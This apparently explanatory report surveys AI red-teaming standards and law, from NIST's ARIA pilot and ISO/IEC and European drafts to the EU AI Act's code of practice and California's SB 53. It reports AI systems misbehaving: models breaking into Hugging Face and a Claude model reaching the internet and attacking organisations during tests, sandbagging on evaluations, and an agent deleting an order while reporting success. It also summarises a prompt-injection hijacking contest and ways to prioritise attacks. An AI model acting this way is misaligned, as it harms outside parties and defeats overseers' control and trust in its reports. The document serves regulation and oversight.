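In January 2026, NIST published AI 800-2, a draft on how to choose and run automated benchmarks, and how to analyse and report the results. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* acknowledges that benchmarks "cannot meet all AI evaluation objectives", but recommends them where an organisation is short of time, expertise or money. NIST expected to write voluntary guidelines for other types of evaluation later.

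One such draft came out that November. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) covers uplift, the extra ability a person gains from using a model, which the novice trial in the previous section would measure. NIST has drafted guidance for two kinds of test that often accompany red-teaming.

The centre that produced AI 800-2 has changed its name twice. The US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, and by October 2026 it was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which uses the newest name, gives advice on incidents during training and testing. "Super Intelligence", or SI, is the Trump administration's term for AI.

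| Document | Subject | Latest stage |
|---|---|---|
| AI 600-1 | Risks of generative AI | Final, July 2024 |
| AI 800-1 | Misuse of dual-use foundation models | Second draft, January 2025; comments closed 15 March 2025 |
| AI 100-2 E2025 | Types of attack | Final, March 2025 |
| AI 800-2 | Automated benchmarks | Draft, January 2026; comments closed 31 March 2026 |
| SP 2400-102 | Types of attack, especially on agents | Draft, 9 November 2026; comments due 18 December |
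| SP 2400-801 | Uplift | Draft, 24 November 2026; comments due 22 February 2027 |
| SI Risk Management Framework 2.0 | Managing AI risk in general | Draft, announced 9 December 2026; open for comment |

The SI Risk Management Framework will replace the general framework of 2023, which AI 600-1 supplements. NIST (2026) announced the draft as the successor to version 1.0 and kept its four headings: govern, map, measure and manage. It is not yet clear whether the new version will treat red-teaming differently, or what will happen to AI 600-1.

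### ARIA: three ways to test the same product

NIST combines red-teaming with two other kinds of testing in its Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) program, which it launched in May 2024. Each product goes through all three. In model testing, evaluators give it a fixed list of prompts. In red-teaming, people try to make it break its rules. In field testing, people use it for an everyday purpose.

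*Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) reports that five organisations entered seven applications in the pilot. The non-profit Humane Intelligence, which had also helped run the 2023 event at DEF CON, organised the red-teaming online in September and October 2024. Any adult living in the United States could join, and 457 people enrolled, according to *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025).

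NIST chose harmless tasks to stand in for dangerous ones. Red-teamers tried to get an application to reveal the endings of television series, which represented private or dangerous information. They tried to make a meal planner ignore a person's dietary needs, which represented harms from personalisation such as bias. In the travel task, they looked for confident falsehoods, such as directions for driving from San Diego to Honolulu. An application could also fail by withholding information it should have given, for example by refusing to discuss television at all.

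The meal planner shows how the three tests differ. Model testers asked for a recipe for hamburgers and hot dogs, then for versions suitable for a vegetarian, a person with nut allergies and a person with coeliac disease. Red-teamers tried to make the application include a forbidden ingredient. They reported how many attacks they had tried, how many had worked, how much effort the attacks took and whether it was obvious when the application had broken a rule. Field testers planned a meal around their own needs or preferences.

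Amironesei and colleagues had annotators examine 508 conversations from the pilot. Asked whether an application had broken its rules, the annotators answered yes 185 times and no 445 times, and could not tell in another 111 cases, or 15 percent. These figures combine all three kinds of testing, so they do not give a success rate for the red team. But they suggest that an attack success rate depends partly on who judges the conversations, even when the rule is only against revealing a plot twist.

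The pilot report also gives example scores for three applications, on a scale where 10 is the highest risk. Each application had a different task, so the scores are comparable only within a row.

| Application | Model testing | Red-teaming | Field testing | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planner | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 | 2.88 |
| Television guide | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 | 4.29 |
| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 | 6.30 |

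In each row, the overall score is the worst of the three results, and a different kind of test produced it each time. Red-teaming alone would have made the meal planner look much safer than the fixed prompts suggested. These results support running more than one kind of test, but the evidence is thin because the fixed lists were very short (eight prompts for the meal planner and three for television) and NIST has not yet worked out how uncertain the scores are.

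According to GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*, Mark Przybocki, a division chief at NIST, valued red-teaming within ARIA for exposing unanticipated effects that later evaluations could examine. But NIST warns in its description of the programme that red-teaming cannot directly show whether a harmful behaviour occurs when people use a product normally. NIST planned field tests with several thousand people to test this.

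ARIA does not certify products, so a company cannot use it to claim that a model has passed. In September 2026, NIST published a manual for planning evaluations of this kind.

### The exercise that tried out NIST's own categories

The best red-teamers from the ARIA pilot went on to a second event at CAMLIS, a security conference in Arlington, Virginia, in October 2024. Humane Intelligence ran the event with a US government partner that Kennedy and colleagues do not name. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* describes the event as part of ARIA.

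Four owners of AI models submitted office software with generative AI. One product could turn text into video, and another could answer questions about a set of documents. The organisers chose red-teamers from the 30 highest scorers in the pilot and divided them into two teams. The teams tried to produce failures in six risk categories and then had to judge how useful each category had been for planning and describing attacks. The event's two stated aims were to assess AI 600-1 as a framework for evaluating risks and to find weaknesses in the products and in their makers' security.

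The Decoder reports that around 40 researchers attended over two days and found 139 new ways to get past the products' safeguards. That number doesn't show how weak the products were, because it was reported without the number of attempts or the severity of each flaw. Details of the flaws might have been more useful to other developers of office software, but the government never released them. WIRED reported in August 2025 that the study had remained unpublished. The Decoder, whose account is second-hand, attributes this to political pressure.

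The organisers' paper doesn't report how many flaws were found or what the participants thought of NIST's categories. Kennedy and colleagues explain that they asked about the categories because critics had complained that the usual lists of AI harms are too general to apply to a particular product, since they ignore the norms and values of its users. The CAMLIS teams were well placed to test whether this complaint applied to AI 600-1. Any feedback they gave the government on which categories worked has not reached other companies using the profile.

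CAISI, NIST's centre, has since published results from a much larger exercise. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a public contest run by Gray Swan, in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack AI agents with prompt injections. At least one attempt succeeded against each of the 13 frontier models, but some models were hijacked far more often than others, and the more capable models were not always more secure. Researchers later tried the successful attacks on other models and found that those that had worked on a robust model often worked on weaker ones, but the reverse was not true. A red team with little time might therefore start with attacks that have already worked on the most robust models.

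### CISA's case for ordinary software testing

CISA places AI red-teaming within TEVV partly to limit costs. Spring and Bawa accept that AI needs some new tools and benchmarks, but want organisations to keep one overall process for testing software, including AI, so that they don't pay for two. This is practical advice for a hospital or power company that already has a testing department and is adding a chatbot.

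Besides the Therac-25, Spring and Bawa give examples from other software, including automatic brakes. They use the brakes to answer the view that AI is a special case because it must cope with situations its designers never saw. Automatic brakes also have to cope with unexpected pedestrians, slippery roads and drivers who follow too closely. Engineers deal with this by estimating how likely such events are and adding a margin of safety.

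Spring and Bawa write that small changes in input can upset ordinary programs too. In 2021, a flaw in the web server NGINX could let an attacker take full control of the machine by altering one or a few bytes of incoming data. They also cite Rice's theorem, a computer science result that no general method can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given non-trivial property. Testers of ordinary software have had to work without complete guarantees for decades.

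These examples lack a complete specification, as AI models do, but engineers can at least test brakes against the agreed goal of not hitting a pedestrian. Engineers could also correct the code once they had found the NGINX flaw, whereas a developer usually cannot trace a jailbreak to a particular line of a language model.

Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) make a broader objection in *Reality Check*, arguing that most AI testing looks at immediate outputs, such as whether an answer is accurate or offensive, and neglects what happens as people come to rely on the technology. A homework assistant could give correct and polite answers in every test while its users gradually learned less mathematics. A red team would not find that by attacking the assistant for two weeks. Like ARIA's evaluation plan, which Schwartz helped to write, the paper recommends combining red-teaming to identify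 failures with field testing to find out to what extent they occur in regular use.

NIST's position is between the two. In AI 600-1, NIST accepts that AI risks "can differ from or intensify traditional software risks", and its twelve categories include emotional entanglement with a chatbot, for which software testing has no obvious precedent. But Spring and Bawa cite ARIA as an example of the testing they mean, and Schwartz and colleagues accept that verification and validation can capture some longer-term effects if evaluators do them in real settings. CISA's framework could therefore answer much of the objection if the agency or company following it pays for field tests as well as attacks. A company that took "ordinary software testing" to mean a security check before release would miss most of what concerns Schwartz and colleagues.

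## What are the formal standards bodies drafting?

ISO and IEC are writing a specification on AI red-teaming, ISO/IEC TS 42119-7, but they are unlikely to finish it before the end of 2027. They have already published a companion on testing AI systems in general, and are drafting another that combines red-teaming with benchmarks for systems that generate text. One European standards body has issued security requirements that don't mention red-teaming but do make testing compulsory for anyone who claims to follow them. The European Commission has put off standards for general-purpose models.

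### The planned specification on red-teaming

South Korea's Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI) proposed the specification, and one of its principal researchers, Jeon Jong Hong, is the editor. ETRI has also formed a consortium with Naver, KT, LG AI Research and other companies to work on international red-teaming standards, according to The Asia Business Daily's *ETRI Leads International Standards for AI Safety and Trustworthiness*. A joint working group of two ISO/IEC committees, one on AI and one on software engineering, is responsible for the specification, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a project entry at the German standards body DIN. The software engineers' involvement helps explain why the drafters treat red-teaming as a kind of software testing.

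ISO/IEC registered the project on 15 April 2025. The Serbian standards body's project page lists it at stage 20.00, the start of the working group's drafting stage. National members have not yet voted on a text. ETRI gives a target completion date of December 2027, which may be optimistic because the companion document on general testing took more than five years.

The official scope, set out in ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 7*, has five items:

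- definitions and terms for red-teaming AI, including what a red team is;
- how to identify risks, decide where red-teaming applies, set objectives and find "attack vectors", the routes an attacker could take;
- methods for planning and carrying out an exercise, aligned "as appropriate" with ISO/IEC 29119, the international standards for software testing;
- procedures for documenting and reporting findings;
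- recommendations for fitting red-teaming into an AI system's life cycle.

The specification will apply to every type of AI system, so its advice has to suit chatbots, programs that read X-rays and programs that score loan applications. It can include general advice, such as basing attacks on a threat model, but it can hardly cover how to look for jailbreaks in a chatbot.

The scope is also limited to "guidance", whereas the scopes of the two companion documents include requirements. If the final text contains only guidance, a customer who wanted binding requirements would need to write them into a contract.

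### The general specification on testing AI

The drafters can build on ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 2* (TS 42119-2, November 2025). Jeon edited it with Stuart Reid, technical director of the software-testing company STA Testing Consulting. An organisation that claims to follow it must test AI systems and their components according to ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119-2, the software-testing standard for test processes, and document the work according to 29119-3.

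Under both TS 42119-2 and the older standards, testers use risk to decide what to test. They list what could go wrong, estimate how likely and serious each problem is, and rank the problems before choosing tests. For the restaurant chain's cooking assistant, a missed nut allergy would probably rank above a leaked sauce recipe and receive more of the budget. Some risks call for a response other than testing, such as deciding that the assistant should never answer allergy questions.

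TS 42119-2 also adds two levels of testing that ordinary software doesn't need. Data quality testing examines the data used to produce the model, and model testing examines the trained model before engineers connect it to the rest of the product. According to ETRI, the AI-specific tests include checks for bias and "drift" (a decline in performance as the world changes after release), as well as adversarial testing, in which testers craft inputs to deceive the model. Red-teaming has its own part of the series because it is more exploratory, with testers trying different attacks to find the system's limits.

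### How an exercise maps to software testing

The standard 29119-2 divides testing processes into three levels. At the organisational level, a company sets its general policy on testing. At the management level, someone plans, monitors and closes a particular round of tests. At the dynamic level, testers prepare the tests, run them and report what went wrong.

Jeon's account of the 2026 working draft divides a red-team exercise into three phases: preparation, execution, and knowledge sharing and reporting. The table matches the usual activities in each phase to the closest process in 29119-2.

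| Phase | Red-team activity | Closest process in 29119-2 | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Decide when the organisation will red-team and who can authorise it | Organisational test process | Organisational |
| Preparation | Choose the risks, threat model, team and budget | Test planning | Management |
| Preparation | Write the first attacks and decide what counts as success | Test design and implementation | Dynamic |
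| Preparation | Arrange accounts, access and a safe copy of the system | Test environment and data management | Dynamic |
| Execution | Carry out the attacks and keep the conversations | Test execution | Dynamic |
| Execution | Move effort to promising attacks and decide when to stop | Test monitoring and control | Management |
| Execution | Write up each finding | Test incident reporting | Dynamic |
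| Knowledge sharing and reporting | Deliver the final report, store the attacks and record lessons | Test completion | Management |
| Knowledge sharing and reporting | Change company policy in response | Organisational test process | Organisational |

Every activity has a counterpart in software testing, so a company with a testing department can use its existing procedures and forms. Spring and Bawa had this benefit in mind when they placed AI red-teaming within ordinary software testing.

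A written plan matters most for deciding when to stop testing. Software testers normally set completion criteria before they begin. The restaurant chain might decide that its team will make at least 200 attempts on each of five risks, and will keep testing any risk that has produced a serious finding in the last two days. Without such a rule, a manager under pressure to release the assistant could end the exercise as soon as the results looked good. But the standard doesn't supply the number 200, and a company could set a very low figure and still have a proper plan.

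Incident reports would help engineers fix the flaws. For a payroll program, a good report gives the version, the input, the output and the severity, so that someone else can reproduce the fault. A report on a language model would also need the settings, the whole conversation, and how many times the team tried the attack and how many times it worked.

Shared documents would also help with the lack of common reporting that Feffer and colleagues criticised. If two companies recorded their threat model, access, number of attempts and stopping rule under the same headings, a reader could at least see why one found more flaws than the other.

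### When there is no expected result

The main difficulty is that red-teaming often has no correct answer to compare with the output, whereas a conventional software test has an expected result. For example, a tester who enters 45 hours of work into a payroll program knows from the overtime rules what the pay should be, and any difference from that figure is an incident.

Testers can sometimes get round this by stating what must not happen. "The reply does not contain the sauce recipe" works well as an expected result, and a program could check it. This is harder when it is unclear what counts as a failure, as it sometimes was to the annotators in NIST's ARIA pilot. It doesn't work for failures that nobody foresaw, such as GPT-4o imitating a user's voice, where the tester had to notice something odd before deciding that it was a fault.

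The software-testing standards are more flexible than the payroll example suggests. They cover unscripted testing, in which testers decide what to try as they go, and ISO/IEC defines testing as activities that help with the "discovery or evaluation of properties" of the thing tested. Red-teaming fits that definition. But even an unscripted tester of a payroll program can check a strange figure against the overtime rules, while a red team often has no such rules.

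Methods for measuring how much of a program the tests have covered also transfer poorly to language models. One common method, equivalence partitioning, groups inputs that the program should treat alike and tests one or more from each group. A payroll tester might try one value below 40 hours and one above. With a language model, two requests that mean the same thing can get opposite responses because one is in a rarer language or is part of a story. A team could test one request from every group it had thought of and still know little about how the model responds to other requests.

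A test case with one input and one result also cannot capture the long-term effects on users that Majumdar and colleagues want red teams to study, although a longer field study could follow the same cycle of planning, execution and reporting.

Because the red-teaming scope includes the words "as appropriate", the drafters can keep the plans and reports but loosen the rules about expected results. It is unclear whether companies that claim to follow TS 42119-2 could use any looser rules, because that document requires them to follow 29119-2 whenever they test an AI system and makes no exception for red-teaming.

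### What the drafters have not settled

Jeon's account leaves open whether the purpose of red-teaming includes measurement. ETRI describes the purpose as identifying vulnerabilities, harmful or biased results and security problems, which a team can do without calculating a rate. If the drafters add measurement, they will have to address repeated attempts and which attacks make a fair sample. They would also come close to the subject of a separate part of the series that ETRI plans on AI benchmarks. If they leave measurement out, a company could follow the specification and report twelve flaws without disclosing whether it made 50 attempts or 50,000.

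The drafters also haven't settled whether red-teamers should test the model, the system or both. The official scope refers throughout to "AI systems", but TS 42119-2 treats the model as something to test separately, before it becomes part of a product. The choice matters most for developers that publish a model for others to download, because they may have no finished product to test. A specification limited to systems could leave the red-teaming to each company that builds on the model, and those companies usually know less about it and have less money for testing. A specification limited to models would miss failures like the one Microsoft's testers found, where a prompt injection made a complete product reveal private user data.

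### Singapore's proposal for systems that generate text

Singapore has proposed a more specific document, TS 42119-8, which covers benchmarking and red-teaming for systems that take a written prompt and produce text. Experts discussed it at a committee meeting in Singapore in April 2026 that more than 35 national bodies were due to attend, SmartCitiesWorld reported. The project is also at stage 20.00, and the working group has prepared a draft, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 8*.

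The proposal, which the British standards body BSI reproduces in *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 8*, distinguishes the two methods much as Microsoft's testers do. Singapore wants one document to cover both because AI safety institutes usually combine them, and it wants the drafters to explain the advantages and limitations of each.

The proposal covers only attacks made through prompts, on the grounds that governments and companies mostly red-team this way. This is narrower than SmartCitiesWorld's description of red-teaming as ethical hackers simulating cyberattacks. The proposal excludes the wider work of penetration testers, as well as data poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with the training data, and model inversion, in which an attacker works out private training data from a model's answers. A team following the document would try to talk the cooking assistant into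 revealing the sauce recipe, but wouldn't check whether someone had planted false recipes in its training data.

Singapore's main aim is to make results reproducible and comparable, yet the proposal rules out specifying quantities such as a minimum number of prompts. That aim and this exclusion seem hard to reconcile, because two laboratories could both follow the document and one could miss a rarely successful attack by trying it fewer times. Singapore has good reason to leave out a minimum, because the right number depends on how serious the harm is and testers would soon do no more than a fixed minimum required. But the results will be comparable only if testers have to report the numbers they chose.

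The limit to text may also become outdated quickly, because many companies now use frontier models as agents that send emails, edit files and buy things. A tester can judge a chatbot from its replies, but an agent may do damage through its actions, such as deleting a customer's order while reporting that all is well. The Korean-led red-teaming specification would cover agents in general terms because it applies to all AI systems. Singapore's document is meant to build on that specification, so a delay to the specification could also delay Singapore's document.

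### ETSI's security baseline

ETSI, the European standards body for telecommunications, has got further than ISO and IEC on requirements. Its *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), numbered EN 304 223, is a full European standard. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting standards. Companies can still choose whether to follow it.

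The standard has 13 principles, and the ninth covers testing. Developers "shall" test every model, application and system they release, as part of a security assessment. Organisations that run an AI system, which ETSI calls system operators, must test it before they put it into use, with the developer's support. Both "should" use independent security testers with skills relevant to the system. Developers should also pass their findings to operators and treat a major update as a new version that needs fresh security tests.

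None of these provisions uses the term red-teaming or names a method. A developer could probably satisfy the testing requirement by having its own staff run a list of known attacks, since independence is only a recommendation. A stricter provision requires developers and operators to ensure that their systems can withstand adversarial attacks and unexpected inputs, which would be difficult to show without a serious attempt to break them.

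ETSI is clearer than the ISO/IEC drafters about models and systems, and its requirements cover both. An organisation must repeat the evaluations of any released model it intends to use. The restaurant chain would therefore have to evaluate the model again, even if its supplier had already tested it, and then test the finished assistant.

ETSI and Singapore also cover different risks, so a developer that followed only one of the two documents would miss something important. ETSI's standard recommends that threat models include data poisoning and model inversion, both of which Singapore's proposal leaves out. Singapore's proposal includes bias among the risks to assess, but ETSI's standard is about security, and a chatbot that gave worse career advice to women could meet every provision in it. ETSI's technical report *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Security Testing of AI* (2024) covers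 technique in more detail.

### CEN-CENELEC and general-purpose models

Two other European bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are writing standards to support the EU's AI Act. If the Commission accepts a standard and cites it in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it is presumed to meet the legal requirements that the standard covers. Such standards, called harmonised standards, therefore carry more legal weight than ETSI's baseline currently does.

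CEN and CENELEC are drafting standards for AI systems in high-risk uses. Hallensleben (2025) contrasts this work with the EU's code of practice, which covers general-purpose models and applies earlier in the supply chain. A company selling software that screens job applicants would use the CEN-CENELEC standards, while the developer of the language model in that software would use the code.

The draft most relevant to red-teaming is CEN-CENELEC's prEN 18282 on cybersecurity, *Artificial intelligence*, which went out to national members for comment in May 2026. Its chapter on verification and testing has a section on adversarial testing, with headings for choosing relevant attacks, designing and running the tests, and stating how much the attacker knows. "Composite and red-team testing" has a separate heading, but it shares a page with two other testing sections and the start of the next chapter,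 so it can only be a few paragraphs long. Unlike Singapore's proposal, the draft covers data poisoning and attacks on confidentiality as well as hostile inputs. It also acknowledges that no set of measures can stop every attack, and it lets a company use alternatives to techniques that are not reasonably attainable if the company justifies those alternatives in its technical documentation.

This work has run late. In October 2025, the two bodies asked for a small group of experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts, aiming to make the standards available by the last quarter of 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). The first harmonised standard under the AI Act, on quality management, reached the Official Journal in October 2026, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*.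 The cybersecurity standard was still a draft, and its catalogue entry gave January 2027 as the publication date. Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho called on the Commission to make the drafting more open in the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

No comparable draft exists for general-purpose models. The AI Act allows the Commission to request standards on the obligations of their developers (*Art. 40 AI Act Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables*, ai-act-law.eu). But Bertuzzi (2025) reported for the news service MLex that the Commission had decided to see first how the code of practice worked, which could leave companies without legal certainty until at least 2030. Waiting has some merit, because a standard written in 2025 might have required methods that suited chatbots but not agents. It also means that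 developers of the most capable models will have no harmonised European standard for adversarial testing for several years, while companies that put those models to high-risk uses may have one in 2027.

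## Where does the law require adversarial testing?

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to carry out and document adversarial testing. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers that don't. California and New York regulate many of the same companies, but their laws let developers choose their tests and mainly require them to publish how they assess risk.

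### Article 55 and Annex XI

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires adversarial testing of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". A systemic risk arises from the abilities of the most advanced models, affects the EU on a large scale and can spread through the products built on a model. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model belongs to this class if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, or if the Commission designates it. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

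Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk to evaluate them with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", including adversarial testing to identify and reduce systemic risks. This wording comes from *Article 55* in the online edition of the Act published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. The article doesn't specify who should attack the model, for how long or by what methods. The standardised protocols it refers to hardly exist yet, since ISO and IEC have not finished their specification on red-teaming.

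The duty covers only systemic risks, such as a model giving help with biological weapons. Testing only whether users can trick a chatbot into swearing would not satisfy it, and a developer that tested thoroughly for systemic risks would not have to run that test at all.

The Future of Life Institute's *Annex XI* lists what the Act requires these developers to record. They must describe their evaluation strategies and results in detail, including their criteria, metrics and how they looked for limitations. "Where applicable", they must also describe what they did to conduct "internal and/or external adversarial testing (e.g. red teaming)". Article 55 makes adversarial testing compulsory for every model in this class, so it is hard to see when "where applicable" would let a developer omit the description. The "and/or" has more practical effect, because it suggests that a developer can satisfy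 the Act using only its own staff.

### What signatories of the code must test

Most of the detail comes from a voluntary code. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, set out what companies that sign its Safety and Security chapter agree to do. Signatories must assess four risks for every model that the chapter covers:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.** The model could help someone cause an attack or accident.
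- **Loss of control.** People could become unable to direct, change or shut down the model reliably.
- **Cyber offence.** The model could make large, sophisticated cyberattacks easier.
- **Harmful manipulation.** The model could distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers.

Companies must also look for other systemic risks. Examples to consider include discrimination, privacy and child sexual abuse material, but each company decides which of these are systemic. A company would therefore not have to test whether its model marks down job applications from women unless it had concluded that this risk was systemic.

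For each risk, signatories must run evaluations that are at least "state of the art", which the glossary defines as going beyond accepted best practice. These must include open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour. Red-teaming appears only in a list of possible methods, alongside benchmarks and studies of how much a model helps people (the novice trial described earlier).

Signatories must, however, test their safeguards "under adversarial pressure", using methods such as jailbreaks or fine-tuning attacks, in which an attacker trains the model further to remove its safeguards. The more a company relies on its safeguards, the more thorough these tests must be. For example, a company can test its filters lightly if it argues that a model is safe because it has too little knowledge of biology to help anyone, but it must test them much harder if the model has extensive knowledge that only the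 filters stop it from sharing.

A signatory could not comply by running only the 500 stock jailbreaks that might have satisfied Biden's executive order, because a fixed list is not open-ended and probably not state of the art.

The code also mentions red-teaming in its older sense. Signatories should have red teams attack their networks and buildings frequently, to check that nobody can steal an unreleased model. They may use another measure instead if it achieves the same objective.

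### How hard evaluators must try

The code requires "model elicitation", which means working to bring out everything a model can do. This is necessary because a chatbot that refuses to answer a question about pathogens may still be able to answer it. Evaluators might give the model more computing time, connect it to tools, rewrite the prompts or fine-tune it. They must also reduce the risk that the model deceives them, for example by sandbagging (deliberately doing badly because it has detected a test).

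Samwald and colleagues set two minimum conditions. Evaluators must be at least as good at eliciting a model's abilities as the people who might misuse it. If the company's risk scenario involves a criminal group that can fine-tune models, for example, the evaluators must fine-tune the model too. Evaluators must also test the model the way customers are likely to use it. If it will work as an agent with a web browser, testing it in a plain chat window is not enough.

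These conditions seem demanding, but the company writes the scenarios, so it could make the test easier by imagining only unskilled attackers. The Commission could object that the scenarios were not "appropriate", but the code doesn't list attackers that every company must consider.

Evaluators must also have enough resources to do the work.

| Resource | What the code expects |
|---|---|
| Access | As appropriate, the model's internal calculations, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards |
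| Information | As appropriate, the developer's standing instructions to the model, relevant training data and earlier test results |
| Time | Enough to design, run and analyse the tests; at least 20 business days is appropriate for most risks and methods |
| Staff | Technical skill combined with knowledge of the risk, shown for example by a doctorate or three years of relevant work |
| Computing and engineering | Enough for long runs and repeats, and for fixing bugs or refusals that make the model look less capable than it is |

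The 20 business days are an example rather than a fixed minimum, so a company could defend a shorter period for a familiar method.

The tests must also be reproducible, accurate within the test setting, and a fair guide to how the model behaves outside it. A company can show this with large samples, repeated runs under different conditions and a record of how the test environment differed from real use. The code does not specify how many times testers should repeat an attack.

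### Outside evaluators and the exceptions

Although the Act appears to allow internal testing alone, signatories of the code must also have qualified outside evaluators test the model for each systemic risk. These evaluators must have no financial, operational or management dependence on the company, but whether they meet that condition is open to dispute when the company pays for their work. They are entitled to the same standard of access, information, time and other resources as the internal team.

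A company does not need outside evaluators for a "similarly safe or safer model". To qualify, the model must score no higher than a reference model on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor gains that do not materially raise the risk. The company must also not foresee any materially different way the model could cause harm, or know of any other difference that would make it riskier. A cheaper, weaker version of an existing chatbot would often qualify, but a new frontier model usually would not because it would score higher than its predecessors.

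The weakness of this exception is the choice of reference model. A company can use any model that was on the market before the code came out in July 2025, provided it knows the model well and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. The older model does not need to have gone through the evaluations the code now requires.

A company is also excused if it searches early for qualified outside evaluators and still cannot appoint any. The code gives a public call open for 20 business days as an example of such a search. The company must then treat the missing evaluation as a source of uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable, and explain to the Commission why nobody suitable took part. This exception is reasonable for nuclear or biological risks, where few people have both the expertise and the necessary security arrangements. Companies could use it as a loophole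 by making their searches too brief or their terms unattractive.

After the tests, a signatory may proceed with a model only if it judges the risks acceptable. Otherwise, it must add safeguards, restrict or withhold the model as necessary, and repeat the assessment. The code partly addresses a 2024 complaint by Feffer and colleagues that no rule required developers to fix the problems red teams found. But each company still defines "acceptable" risk in a framework it writes itself.

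### Who has signed, and what a signature is worth

Companies don't have to sign the code. Under Article 55, they may rely on it to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard exists. Companies that follow neither the code nor a harmonised standard must show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance". Following the code does not give a company the legal presumption of compliance that a harmonised standard would, and Samwald and colleagues write that adherence to the code is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance.

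A company that signs has the practical advantage of knowing what the European Commission will look for. One that has not signed would have to defend its methods from scratch, although it could also argue for less testing. The Commission says there is no deadline for signing.

About 26 companies were among the first to sign the European Commission's AI code, and Meta refused, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). The Commission's list of signatories includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral AI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list either. Article 55 still applies to all three non-signatories if they put a model with systemic risk on the EU market.

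### What the Commission has done since August 2026

Developers' duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can now evaluate a model, restrict access to the market and impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million. An implementing regulation that took effect on 10 August sets out how the Commission gains technical access to models and appoints independent experts, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

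Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff shortly before the enforcement powers began. With so few people, the Commission will probably have to rely on developers' own test results for most models and examine only a few itself.

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these developers, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of how people use the models (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*).

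The first big dispute is about accidents during testing. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and Anthropic said that a Claude model had reached the internet during tests and attacked three organisations. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said on 11 September that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the office found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Constantin, who cites Euronews.

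By early December, the Commission was preparing formal investigations that could open that month or in January, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Officially, the Commission had only sent requests and was still assessing the replies.

It is unclear whether the Act covers these incidents. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities" before they go on the market, and lawyers have argued that this exemption means the Act does not cover testing. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

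Both companies have signed the code, which commits them to assess risks throughout a model's life, including during development, and to use sandboxes (isolated computing environments) to stop models from copying themselves out. But the code is voluntary and cannot extend the Act to activities the Act exempts. If the lawyers are right, the EU can require a developer to attack its model before selling it but has little power under the Act over how safely the developer runs those attacks. The Commission has not yet decided a case on how much adversarial testing Article 55 requires.

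### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It covers developers of models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's figure, and most of its duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, defined as risks that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Such an incident could involve, for example, a model that helps with a biological weapon or evades its developer's control.

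SB 53 requires large developers to publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a new frontier model, including the results and the extent to which they used outside evaluators. The law doesn't prescribe red-teaming or any other test, but it requires developers to follow their own frameworks, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A developer that had promised to have outside experts red-team every model for biological misuse would break the law if it skipped the red-teaming. It would have much more freedom to choose its methods if it had promised only to "assess biological risk by suitable methods".

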